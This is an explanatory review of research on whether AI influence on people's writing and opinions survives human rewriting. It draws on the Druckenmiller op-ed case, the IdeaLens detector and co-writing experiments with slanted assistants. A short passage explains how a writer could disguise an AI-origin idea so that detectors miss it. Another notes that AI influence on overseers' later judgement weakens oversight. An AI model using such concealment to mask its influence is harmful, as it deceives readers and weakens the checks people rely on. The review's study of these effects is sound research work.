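# Does AI influence on human thinking survive the human rewriting the text?

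## What would it mean for AI influence to survive a rewrite?

Many people who write with AI systems correct a draft, put it into their own words, or take an outline and write the text themselves. A rewrite here means any human reworking of AI text or ideas. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study what influence the AI still has on the text and the writer's opinions afterward. The question also matters for AI oversight, because people who check AI systems may draft their verdicts with AI help.

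A newspaper article brought this issue to wide public attention in August 2026. On 24 August, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down yields on US government bonds. The economist Claudia Sahm then posted a result from Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, that rated the article 100 percent AI. "Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller said in an interview for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, comparing this to using a calculator for math. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

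The detector's result and Druckenmiller's account conflict less than they seem to. Pangram divides a document into windows of a few hundred words and flags each window that probably contains AI text. The organisers of NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference that screened submissions with the tool, warn that a score of 100% means only that every window was flagged. An op-ed fills only a few windows, and each could contain some human sentences.

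Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, defended the article on other grounds. He cared whether a piece reflects the author's "original argument", and he thought nobody could doubt that this one was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. In a later column, excerpted in Roush's *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2026), Gigot wrote that "the ideas were his" and compared AI to the speechwriters whom politicians and chief executives employ. The comparison has some force, because junior staff and PR firms have long ghostwritten op-eds for big names, as Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) notes. Yet Gigot forbids his own opinion staff to let AI draft a column. According to Nover's *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (2026), the Journal also didn't tell readers that AI had been used, even after Druckenmiller confirmed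 it. The *Financial Times*, by contrast, bans AI from the writing process. That same month, it attached a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann after learning that AI had condensed a longer draft.

### Who wrote the words, and who had the ideas

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, use the Druckenmiller case to distinguish prose provenance, or who wrote a text's words, from idea provenance, or who decided its claims, events and organisation. The Financial Times rule concerns prose provenance, while Gigot's defence concerns idea provenance. Rajendhran and colleagues object that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Their detector, which judges a text's ideas from an outline, rated the op-ed's ideas as AI-generated, though they say that such a prediction is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked.

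Gigot's defence also combines two separate claims, that Druckenmiller holds the opinions and that they originated with him. An author can sincerely hold an opinion, and defend it in public, after first reading it in a chatbot's reply that morning. Druckenmiller's decades in financial markets make this unlikely for his main thesis, but they are weaker evidence about where each supporting reason came from.

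Publishers and conferences have begun to treat AI's contribution to ideas differently from its help with wording. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Polishing language is green because it adds no "new intellectual content". Uses that do add such content are amber and need human verification and disclosure. Presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human-derived is red. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has a *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* that requires authors to disclose help from large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) with hypotheses, conceptual frameworks and the interpretation of results. It only recommends disclosure for drafting or editing the paper. But it also only recommends disclosure for brainstorming and searching for research topics, where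 many ideas begin, so it does not separate ideas from wording cleanly.

NeurIPS required human authors to substantially write their own submissions to its 2026 position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view. The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) outright and said another 123 would face rejection unless their authors supplied evidence. Although the rule was about who wrote the words, the evidence the chairs wanted was largely about ideas. Authors had to provide a saved "pre-AI" version showing that they had developed the substance on their own, and an analysis showing that the AI's edits had not added any substance.

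### Where AI enters the work of writing

The split between ideas and words has an older basis in the psychology of writing. In 1981 Linda Flower and John R. Hayes published a model that researchers still use to study writing with AI. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes the model's four processes. Planning is generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating is turning the plan into sentences, and reviewing is evaluating and revising the text. Monitoring is deciding when to move between the other three.

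AI can enter at any of these points. A writer who asks a chatbot for five arguments hands over part of the planning. One who supplies the arguments and asks for paragraphs hands over the translating, and one who submits a finished text for comments hands over part of the reviewing. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie, 2025) describes delegated drafting as a change from plan/write/review to plan/delegate/review, in which the person edits sentences the AI composed.

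A writer who delegates the sentences to an AI may also delegate some of the thinking. Flower and Hayes held that writers go back and forth between planning, writing and revising, so Yukita and colleagues expect a writer who skips the composing to lose some of that continuity. How much thinking the writer delegates also depends on how detailed the plan is. A person who asks in one line for "an op-ed on working from home" leaves most of the claims to the AI along with the prose.

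Hayes later became dissatisfied with the scheme and, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), removed the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate processes and added motivation and transcription, the physical act of getting words down. The older division is still more useful for locating the AI's contribution.

### Four kinds of rewrite

In post-editing, a person starts from a complete AI draft and changes what seems wrong or ugly. In paraphrasing, the person keeps the draft's content and replaces its sentences. Writing from an AI outline leaves more to the person, who receives only a list of points and writes all the prose. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories this way, from outlines of AI-generated stories whose text the writers never saw.

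In co-writing, a writer has the lightest contact with AI text when they read a suggestion, ignore it and type something else. Even this interrupts them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an assistant that displayed text after a pause of about two seconds. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one complained. "I'm reading the sentence."

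In an invented example, an employee has to write a page on whether the firm should let staff work from home, and an AI system produces this sentence: "Remote work offers real flexibility, but its hidden cost falls on junior staff, who learn the job by overhearing senior colleagues." The sentence contains a concession (flexibility), a claim (remote work harms junior staff) and a reason (they learn by overhearing).

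| Kind of rewrite | What the employee writes | What disappears | What remains on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the draft | "Remote work is flexible, but it costs junior staff, who learn the job by overhearing senior colleagues." | Two stock phrases | Most of the wording, and all of the content |
| Paraphrasing it | "New people pick up the work by listening to old hands. At home there is nobody to listen to." | The wording and the concession | The claim and the reason |
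| Writing from an outline that lists "cost to junior staff" | "I would have sunk in my first year without someone at the next desk to check my figures." | The wording, the concession and the AI's reason | The claim, with a reason from the employee's own memory |
| Writing after seeing the sentence and ignoring it | "I save nine hours a week on the train, though our trainees may need us in on some days." | The wording and the reason | Perhaps the thought of trainees |

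The last row has a "perhaps" because the employee may have had the trainees in mind from the start, and studying the text cannot show whether that is so.

### Four places where influence can remain

A reader or a detector can look for the AI's wording and ideas in the text, but can't see there whether the writer's beliefs have changed. After finishing, the employee may be more certain that working from home harms junior staff, even if the final text doesn't make that claim. Researchers call this an attitude shift, and they measure it by asking for the writer's opinion and comparing the answer with a control group's or with the writer's own earlier answer.

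The last place is later unaided judgement, meaning the person's verdict on a new case before they see any AI output about it. Six months later, the employee assesses another department's plan for home working without consulting an AI, and marks it down for neglecting trainees. That verdict would look entirely human even if the earlier AI text had influenced it. Anchoring is a more immediate effect, in which a first answer pulls the judgement of someone who has just seen it. Carry-over into later judgement would be a serious matter for an overseer, a person whose task is to check, rate or approve the work of an AI system, because the check is worth most when the overseer's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

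The AI's influence on a text is a poor guide to its influence on what the writer believes. A hurried employee can leave the AI's sentence almost intact without believing it, and a careful one can replace every word and still be convinced by what it said.

### Influence as a difference

Influence, then, is the difference between what a person writes or believes after exposure to AI output and what the same person would have written or believed without it. Statisticians have a compact notation for this. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome with exposure and *Y*(0) the outcome without it, where the outcome is something one can score, such as an opinion on a seven-point scale or whether an essay mentions junior staff. The influence on that person is

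*Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

Influence survives a rewrite if this difference is still there, in any of the four places, when the person has finished rewriting.

Nobody can observe both terms for one person at one time, because the employee either saw the AI's sentence or did not. Experimenters therefore randomly assign some people to write with the assistant and others, the control group, to write on the same question without it. In a large enough sample, the two groups start out with similar opinions, so the difference between their average opinions afterwards estimates the assistant's average influence.

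Besides their interviews, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment that used this design. In that experiment, 462 people wrote about social media without AI, 423 wrote with an assistant set up to favour social media, and 406 wrote with one set up to criticise it. Because the last two groups both had an assistant, a difference between them points to the slant of the suggestions.

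Simpler comparisons can mislead. Asking people's opinions before and after they write with AI doesn't separate the AI's influence from the effect of composing an essay, which may change the writer's mind by itself. This is why the control group has to write one too. Comparing people who accepted suggestions with people who refused them is worse. Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they accepted a suggestion mainly because they broadly agreed with it, so the people who accepted would have differed from the others from the start.

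Similarity between an AI text and a human one does not prove that the AI influenced the person. One participant meant to write that social media helps people with shared interests find each other, and the assistant then displayed text "along the lines of what I was thinking". The match could have arisen without any influence, or the writer may even have influenced the assistant, which based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. A person and a language model can also produce the same argument because both have been exposed to it many times.

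It is just as easy to miss influence that is there. Another participant shared the assistant's low opinion of social media but "probably would've given a different reason" for it. Comparing only the two opinions would have missed this change in the argument. A writer who dislikes a suggestion may also argue against it, in which case the AI causes the text to differ from its suggestion. These participants were recalling their thoughts minutes after writing, so their remarks illustrate the problem but cannot measure its size. Writers' own impressions are also doubtful evidence, because Bhat and colleagues report that their participants felt in full control and did not notice the AI's influence.

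An experiment of this kind produces an average, which cannot settle a dispute about one author. The closest substitute is a record from before the author's exposure to AI. The "pre-AI" version that NeurIPS asks for is one example. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* creates another by requiring peer reviewers who use AI on any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment of the paper. Such a record shows what the person thought at the time, but not what they would have added with another hour of unassisted work. Gigot produced no such record for the Druckenmiller op-ed. He based his assurance that the ideas were the author's own on having known the author for a long time.

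## How much of an AI draft is left after a person edits or rewrites it?

When people edit an AI draft, much of its style usually remains, even if they are trying to sound like themselves. The AI's ideas can still be recognisable when a person writes every sentence themselves. The evidence on ideas is weaker, because it comes mainly from studies in which researchers told writers to follow an AI outline.

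### Style after editing

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts that call for a personal voice, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each participant chose six of eight tasks and typed in some details for each, for example where the couple met. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, an OpenAI model turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, which the participant edited to sound like their own writing. The researchers excluded anyone who never changed a draft.

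To compare styles, Baumler and colleagues used LUAR, a model that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for texts by the same author and dissimilar lists for texts by different authors, even when the content varies. If two texts have the lists **u** and **v**, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

(**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

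which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In a check on the unaided texts, LUAR picked out the one by the same author from 81 candidates 45% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

The study's effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Editing made the drafts more similar to the participant's own unaided writing (*g* = 0.55, 95% interval 0.38 to 0.71) and less similar to AI text (*g* = −0.41). The edited texts were also closer to that participant's own writing than to other participants' writing. But they were still much closer to AI style than to the participant's unaided style (*g* = −1.43, interval −1.55 to −1.32).

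On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, editing raised the text's raw similarity score to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69, which closed a little under half of the gap between the two scores. Different editors also left much the same things in place, so an edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than its own editor's unaided writing (*g* = 1.14).

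The participants did not seem to notice. When they rated how well each text captured their voice, they scored the edited drafts about as highly as the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01, interval −0.17 to 0.19). Their ratings correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (*r* = 0.244).

One possible reason is that editors look for a few well-known signs of AI prose. Participants deleted 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. But words such as "exploring" and "guiding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts and at most once in the unaided texts, and participants removed each only twice. Another possible reason is that LUAR measures things people don't regard as their style. One participant added two lines with a typo and missing spaces after commas, which raised the text's similarity to their own writing from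 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected those errors, the score fell to 0.70.

Two of the study's examples show how much the outcome varied. One participant, writing an apology, changed roughly one word for every three in the draft, switched to British spelling and admitted to causing "a bit of a scene in the restaurant". Pangram's AI score for the letter fell from almost 1 to almost 0, although most of the AI's sentences remained with small changes. Another participant changed fewer than one word in ten of their wedding vows. They replaced "My love" with "My soon to be husband" but kept the draft's picnic that turned into a dance and its cosy nights on the couch. Pangram's score did not change, and the edited vows were slightly less similar to the participant's own writing than the draft had been.

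These measurements may understate how well people recovered their own style, because the researchers had only two short unaided texts from each person, written for different occasions than the edited ones. A second style model showed the same pattern with a larger gap. However, Rajendhran and colleagues ran their detectors on this dataset and then left it out of their results because of data-quality problems, so the exact effect sizes should be treated with some caution.

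The experiment also tests only style. Participants supplied the details in advance so that they could focus on the draft's style instead of correcting its facts. The experiment therefore can't show whether people keep an argument that an AI gives them.

Some editors keep far less of the wording. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) reports how one professional edited an AI system's answers to a form's questions. The professional kept 7.9% of the AI's answer text overall, and 1.2% or less in half of the 44 answers. Yet about a fifth of the professional's final answer text came from the AI. This share is higher because the AI had written much more than the professional submitted.

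This was a single case, and none of the AI's text remained in the pricing answers because the AI had left placeholders there for a human to fill in. Other editors change less. Rajendhran and colleagues set aside two collections of human-edited AI drafts, one of them edited by professionals, because most of the AI's prose was still in them.

### Separating a text's ideas from its words

None of these comparisons can find an idea that survives in completely new words. IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues applied to the Druckenmiller op-ed, removes the wording before assessing the text. A language model classifies the document by format, such as news or creative writing, then reduces it to an outline. Each item has a role, such as "Evidence" or "Rebuttal", and a short description of what the author says at that point. The op-ed became 17 items. One, with the role "Evaluation",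 records the view that the Treasury's bond purchases were "an attempt at price management".

Such an outline can still contain the author's own phrases, which a detector might use as a shortcut, so for the training data another model paraphrases each outline without seeing the original document. In the op-ed's outline, the phrase about price management became "a mechanism for controlling prices". After this step, fewer than 1% of the five-word sequences in an outline also appeared in its source. The paraphrasing also gave the outlines an AI-like style. Pangram classed only 0.3% of the text in the outlines of human documents as human. IdeaLens still distinguished these outlines from the outlines of AI documents with few errors, so it must have used something other than ordinary signs of style.

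No large collection records who had the ideas in each document, so the researchers trained IdeaLens on about a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as either fully human or fully AI. They assumed that in most of these the words and the ideas came from the same source. IdeaLens received the paraphrased outlines and learned to predict Pangram's labels. The researchers then set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of a separate set of 80,000 human documents.

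They also trained a control model, ProseLens, from the same language model and on the same documents and labels, except that ProseLens read the original text. Both detectors do well when the words and the ideas have the same source. When a person writes up an AI's ideas, or an AI writes up a person's, a detector that tracks ideas should disagree with one that tracks prose.

### Fifty stories from AI outlines

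The researchers tested the first of these combinations with the 50 stories that 17 computer scientists wrote from AI outlines. The writers worked in person, which made them less likely to get help from an AI. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the stories, or 68% (95% interval 54% to 79%). Pangram 4, the newest version of the commercial detector, flagged 8%, and ProseLens flagged none.

All three detectors had flagged nearly all of the original AI stories, so the human prose kept Pangram and ProseLens from detecting the AI's part, though IdeaLens often still detected it. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third prose detector, which measures how heavily an AI has edited a text. Its results matched those of Pangram and ProseLens: it flagged 90% of the AI originals and none of the human versions.

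Names account for a small part of this. The AI often used the names "Mara" for characters and "Bellweather" for towns, and writers picked them up from its outlines. When the researchers replaced the names with random ones, IdeaLens's average probability of AI ideas in the stories fell from 79.8% to 69.4%.

### AI prose from human plans

The reverse test checks whether IdeaLens flags anything written from an outline, in which case the 68% would mean little. The researchers had AI models write new versions of 237 human-written web documents from six prompts, each revealing more of the human's plan. For a blog post about a restaurant, the shortest prompt was only a request for a review of a restaurant visit. Later prompts added the themes, then the order of the roles, and finally the content of each item, such as an opening that contrasts people who dread winter with those who look forward to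 fireplaces.

| What the AI received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by ProseLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type and subject | 94.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Also the themes | 86.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Also the order of the roles | 78.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an order to add nothing | 6.8% | 86.5% | 92.4% |

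An AI wrote every word of these documents, and the two prose detectors flagged most of them regardless of how much the human supplied. IdeaLens flagged fewer as the human supplied more, with the largest drop when the prompt first included the content of each point. By this measure, when a person gives an AI only a theme and a structure, the AI still supplies most of the ideas.

More detailed prompts alone did not lower the rate. In a repeat of the procedure with 263 documents that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, IdeaLens flagged at least 96% at every level of detail. It also performed well on finished human texts that an AI had rewritten. In a set of student essays rewritten by an AI that preserved their content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6%, while Pangram 4 flagged 94.3%.

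### What marks an AI idea

Rajendhran and colleagues then examined which ideas IdeaLens scored as human and which as AI. They used AI models to propose features that separated the two groups and to rate 13,616 outline items on 79 of these features. For 64 of the 79, IdeaLens's scores clearly differed in the expected direction.

The features suggest that human and AI ideas differ in how specific and how candid they are. A human camera review mentions that the battery hatch can't be opened on a tripod, which could change a buyer's mind, while an AI speaker review praises "premium audio fidelity", a phrase that would suit almost any speaker. AI ideas can also look specific without being usable. One text recommends "Agile methodologies" for technical problems but never explains how to apply them. AI drafts also include claims that go beyond the evidence, such as a "permanent legacy" for a new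 car, and leave out drawbacks. Human ideas more often include a source that a reader could look up or a drawback that the writer could not avoid.

Marin (2026), in *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas*, made a similar list after reviewing philosophy papers for journals. The first entry is complaining that existing research isn't comprehensive enough without saying what would be. The second is referring to a literature without naming any works in it. The overlap is suggestive, but Marin only suspected that AI had shaped those papers.

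People wrote vague and one-sided text long before chatbots, so a detector that relied on these features alone would wrongly flag a lot of human writing. IdeaLens flagged only 0.01% of about 10,000 web pages from 2019. Each feature is still a weak sign on its own, and the list describes what IdeaLens responds to, which may differ from what distinguishes AI ideas from human ones.

The features also suggest how a rewriter could keep an AI idea but hide its origin. The employee writing about home working might take the claim about junior staff from an AI, then add a figure from the firm's training records and admit an exception. The claim would then have a checkable source and a stated limit, so it may look human to a detector even though the employee got it from the AI.

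### What the 68% can support

The story writers were told to follow the AI's outline "as closely as possible", keep the events in order, omit nothing and add only minimal details. On average, 94.1% of an outline reappeared in the finished story. The experiment shows that a detector can often recognise an AI's plan when a person writes the story in their own words, but not how much of the plan people would keep if they were free to change it.

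The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed may give some idea of what more freedom would do. Their writers also generally followed the outlines, but they added new events or details about the imagined world. Twelve of the 16 had speculative or fantasy elements, which leave room for such additions. This explanation is plausible but unproven without knowing how many of the 34 stories that IdeaLens caught also had those elements.

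IdeaLens can also analyze a full text instead of an outline. In that mode it flagged only 3 of the 50 stories (6%), while still flagging all 50 AI originals. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the full stories contain details from the human author that the outline leaves out. If they are right, the 68% applies to plot-level ideas. A writer who invents the dialogue and small incidents also decides part of what the story says, and an outline of a dozen items omits much of that.

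But the 6% may partly reflect prose style. IdeaLens flagged 54% of the AI documents written strictly from human outlines when run on their full text, compared with 6.8% when run on their outlines. The detector appears to rely more on wording when it has the full text.

The result is harder to interpret because no control group wrote stories from the outlines of human stories under the same instructions. Some of the flags could come from the exercise itself, since writing to someone else's plan might produce the kind of generic story that IdeaLens associates with AI. The reverse test offers some reassurance, because documents written strictly from human outlines seldom triggered the detector, but the writer there was an AI and most of the documents were not fiction.

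The training labels add further uncertainty because Pangram's labels describe prose. A person's write-up of an AI's ideas would have counted as human, and an AI-polished human essay could have counted as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram made almost no errors on the texts tested, which suggests that the labels would be reliable at least for prose. But in the IdeaLens results, Pangram 4 flagged only 73.4% of the 263 documents that an earlier version had labelled as AI-written. Rajendhran and colleagues did not measure how much these errors affect IdeaLens, and the errors could have raised or lowered the 68%.

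The sample is also small, with only 50 short stories, all based on the output of one AI model. The interval of 54% to 79% was calculated as if the stories were independent, although each writer produced about three. The figure also depends on the detector's threshold and the language model it is built on. With a threshold set for creative writing alone, IdeaLens flagged 80% of the stories, while a version built on a much smaller language model flagged 28%.

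Newer AI systems may leave fainter traces in a story's ideas. IdeaLens detected between 51% and 79% of stories by four models released after its training data ended, compared with 97% for older models. The two lowest rates were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 still detected at least 99% of each of the four models' stories from their prose.

### Rewriters who are free to change the content

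Researchers can measure what people choose to keep from an AI draft only if they have the draft and the writers were free to change it. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes one such case, in which experts turned an AI draft on climate change into a finished report. The researchers matched sentences in the two texts by meaning and found that most of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the report. The report was longer than the draft, though, and most of its sentences had no counterpart there. The experts seem to have kept much of the AI's content and added a larger amount of their own.

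Matching sentences by similarity probably overstates how much of the AI draft survived. "The risk is well established" and "the risk is doubtful" can get a high similarity score despite disagreeing, so an expert who corrected the AI's claim could appear to have kept it.

IdeaLens is poorly suited to such mixed texts because it labels a whole document as either human or AI. Its underlying probabilities are more informative. The average probability of AI ideas was 4.1% for human reviews that an AI had only polished, 68.5% for peer reviews that an AI wrote from a reviewer's notes, and 77.1% for reviews that an AI wrote from the paper alone.

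*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a more direct approach, also with peer reviews. An AI writes a review based on a human one, and a second model compares each sentence of the AI review with the human original. It labels the sentence's idea "Human" if the original fully implies it, "Hybrid" if the original partly implies it, and "AI" if none of it comes from the original. The same method could be used to compare a person's finished sentences with the AI draft they started from. Because the labels depend on what the earlier text implies, the method should also distinguish a corrected claim from a repeated one. It would work only for writers who had saved the draft.

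## Do AI ideas appear in the sentences people write themselves?

Writers often take up an AI assistant's topics in sentences they type themselves, sometimes to argue against the assistant. It is harder to tell how often the assistant causes this, because its suggestions also depend on what the writer has already typed. Some experiments seem to show that people's own writing changes little when they use AI, but they mainly measured how varied the texts were or which side they took, and a writer can borrow a topic without changing either.

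### How writers react to a suggestion

Bhat and colleagues interviewed their 19 participants immediately after the writing task while replaying the session on screen. The replay showed the text and the suggestions as they appeared, and the interviewer paused it to ask what the person had been thinking at that moment. As in the earlier experiment, the topic was social media and the assistant took one side. The researchers describe three stages and call the whole process reactive writing.

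The influence begins when a suggestion captures the writer's attention. Participants started with their own material, such as a wife who had lost friends in political fights online. When a suggestion appeared at the cursor, they began to judge it instead of continuing their own thought. One said that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. Another, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to leave the assistant no pause in which to interrupt.

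The logs of the 1,291 earlier sessions fit this account. People with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Some of that was ordinary pausing, so the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the control group's sessions and found they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. They attribute the other 40 seconds or so to reading and evaluating the suggestions.

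Participants also included suggestions because they agreed with them, but their standard for agreement was often low. One accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong" and ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment. This participant may have judged each sentence soundly, but they were choosing among points supplied by a slanted assistant. A third read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

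In the last stage, personalisation, writers adapt the AI suggestions they have accepted. Some edits were tiny, such as replacing "however" with "but". One participant removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The same person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, felt that it needed a reason, and added one from their own experience. They wrote about that experience without help, but might never have done so if the AI had not suggested the claim.

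Some suggestions influenced what participants wrote about even when the participants rejected them and expressed their own opinions. One participant, whose assistant favoured social media, found its text annoying and decided to replace it with something "much more negative", saying the suggestions were "making me want to argue against this". A second participant also disagreed with a suggestion and wrote negatively about the same topic.

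One of the interviewed writers denied that the AI had influenced them "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions", which overlooks the effect that rejected suggestions can have. Participants in another co-writing study, *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), instead expected suggestions to affect their style and arguments even if they tried to prevent it, though this was only their prediction.

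### Suggested topics in self-typed text

Nineteen interviews can show that something happens but not how common it is, so Bhat and colleagues turned to the logs from an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which also found a change in writers' opinions. The logs record every keystroke and every accepted suggestion, so they separate what people typed from what they accepted. On average, writers with an assistant typed 63% of their sentences without accepting anything, accepted 11.5% whole, and combined their own typing with accepted text in the rest.

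Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as mental health, privacy, and addiction and distraction. They compared how often each topic came up in the suggestions with how much people wrote about it. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the writing in its users' final texts. Text on this topic that users typed themselves made up 7.5%.

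| Relation between suggestions and writing | Whole text | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing on a topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Variation in topic frequency that matches variation in the suggestions | 85% | 51% |

The relation is weaker in self-typed text but still clear. At face value, people typed a little under half of the extra words themselves. The average of 1.95 words probably combines many suggestions that led to no extra words with a few that led to a whole sentence.

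The odds of an event, which are easy to misread as its probability, are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of people would write about privacy without seeing a suggestion on it, so the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 raises the share to about 29%, and multiplying by 3.97 raises it to about 50%.

### Why these figures do not show cause

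Bhat and colleagues write that their work is "not strictly causal", and one good reason for caution is that the suggestions continued what the writer had typed. When Jakesch and colleagues built the assistant, they found that if a writer argued strongly for one side, the model took the same side. They therefore inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model which side to take. The suggestions still partly depended on the writer. Human raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, but only 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun did.

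The hidden instruction set which side the assistant argued but not which topics it raised, so the assistant could probably pick up topics from the writer even more easily than opinions. Someone who types "Teenagers can't put their phones down" is likely to see a suggestion about addiction. The logs then contain a suggestion and self-typed text on the same topic, although the writer raised it first.

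Some topics are also popular even without AI. Both assistants often suggested keeping in touch with friends and family, which many people would mention anyway. The model formulas Bhat and colleagues list have no term for a topic's popularity without AI, so popularity alone could produce a positive correlation. Session length could also produce one in the word counts, since people who write more tend to pause more often, see more suggestions and type more words on most topics.

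The figures for self-typed text might also be too low. A person about to write a sentence on addiction may accept the assistant's version instead, so the sentence isn't counted as self-typed even though the topic was the writer's own. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out, so 1.95 and 1.65 are best read as signs of a connection and not as the size of an effect.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore probably changed what people wrote about.

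Bhat and colleagues dropped incomplete and unusual sessions, which removed about 17% of each AI group but only 9% of the control group. This difference makes comparisons with the control group less reliable than comparisons between the two assistants.

However, these group differences concern the whole text, including the suggestions people accepted. A sharper test would be whether people with the critical assistant typed more about addiction in their own words than people with the favourable one. Both groups would start with the same interest in the topic, so its popularity could not explain a difference. Bhat and colleagues plot each assistant's figures separately, but their reported statistics combine all the topics and both assistants.

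### A full answer and an outline

Topic labels also can't show whether a writer has picked up the AI's wording or tone. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured similarity in wording and tone separately, and built an editor that shows these similarities to the writer. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob comes to meet his old friend Jimmy, now a policeman, who realises that Bob is a wanted man.

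Each participant did one task with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. In the analysis task, participants judged whether Bob's decision to wait for Jimmy was wise, and the AI suggestion was a finished paragraph answering the question. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a sentence on what to explore.

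Welzel and Vincent scored every response for similarity to the AI's suggestion, including responses from people who had not seen it. Those people's scores measure how much similarity comes just from writing about the same story.

| Kind of similarity | Basis of the score | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Distinct words in both texts, as a share of those in either | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
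| Structure | Words together with their parts of speech | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |
| Meaning | A language model's numerical summary of each text | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and the researchers set their threshold at 0.05. By that standard, similarity in wording, structure and sentiment rose, but the rise in similarity of meaning could be due to chance.

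These results don't show that people borrowed the AI's words and tone but not its meaning. The meaning score rose by 0.26 standard deviations, almost as much as the wording score (0.29). The unaided responses already scored 0.64 for meaning, which left less room to detect a change. The wording result is also borderline. If the researchers had divided their significance threshold by four to account for the four tests, only the sentiment result would have passed. They describe the tests as exploratory.

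Most of the increase came from the analysis task. Wording similarity in that task rose from 0.104 to 0.128, and the sentiment score doubled from 0.070 to 0.147. In the creative task, only the sentiment score clearly rose, from 0.011 to 0.036.

A full answer probably influenced people more than an outline did because it gave them more to borrow. The AI's paragraph contained a verdict on Bob ("a tragic misjudgment"), three quotations from the story to support it, and a conclusion about friendship and duty. Writers given the outline still had to write every sentence of the scene themselves.

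But the study cannot confirm this explanation, because the full answer came only with the analysis task and the outline only with the creative one. People writing a scene told by a policeman would have little use for an essay's phrasing, even if the AI gave them a full essay. Two of the outline's five points, Jimmy's arrival and his reaction to finding that Bob was wanted, were also in the instructions, so people who never saw the outline would have covered some of the same points. The outline was also short, so it contained fewer words for a response to match.

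Participants' accounts suggest that the scores missed some of the outline's influence. Of the people who saw the outline, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of those who saw the full answer. Of these 37, 22 said the suggestion had given them direction, while only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. An outline can determine what a scene covers without leaving phrases a similarity score would detect. Similarly, AI plots remained recognisable in stories that people wrote entirely in their own words. The scores also cover the whole response, so they include any phrases that people copied.

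### Diversity in the writers' own text

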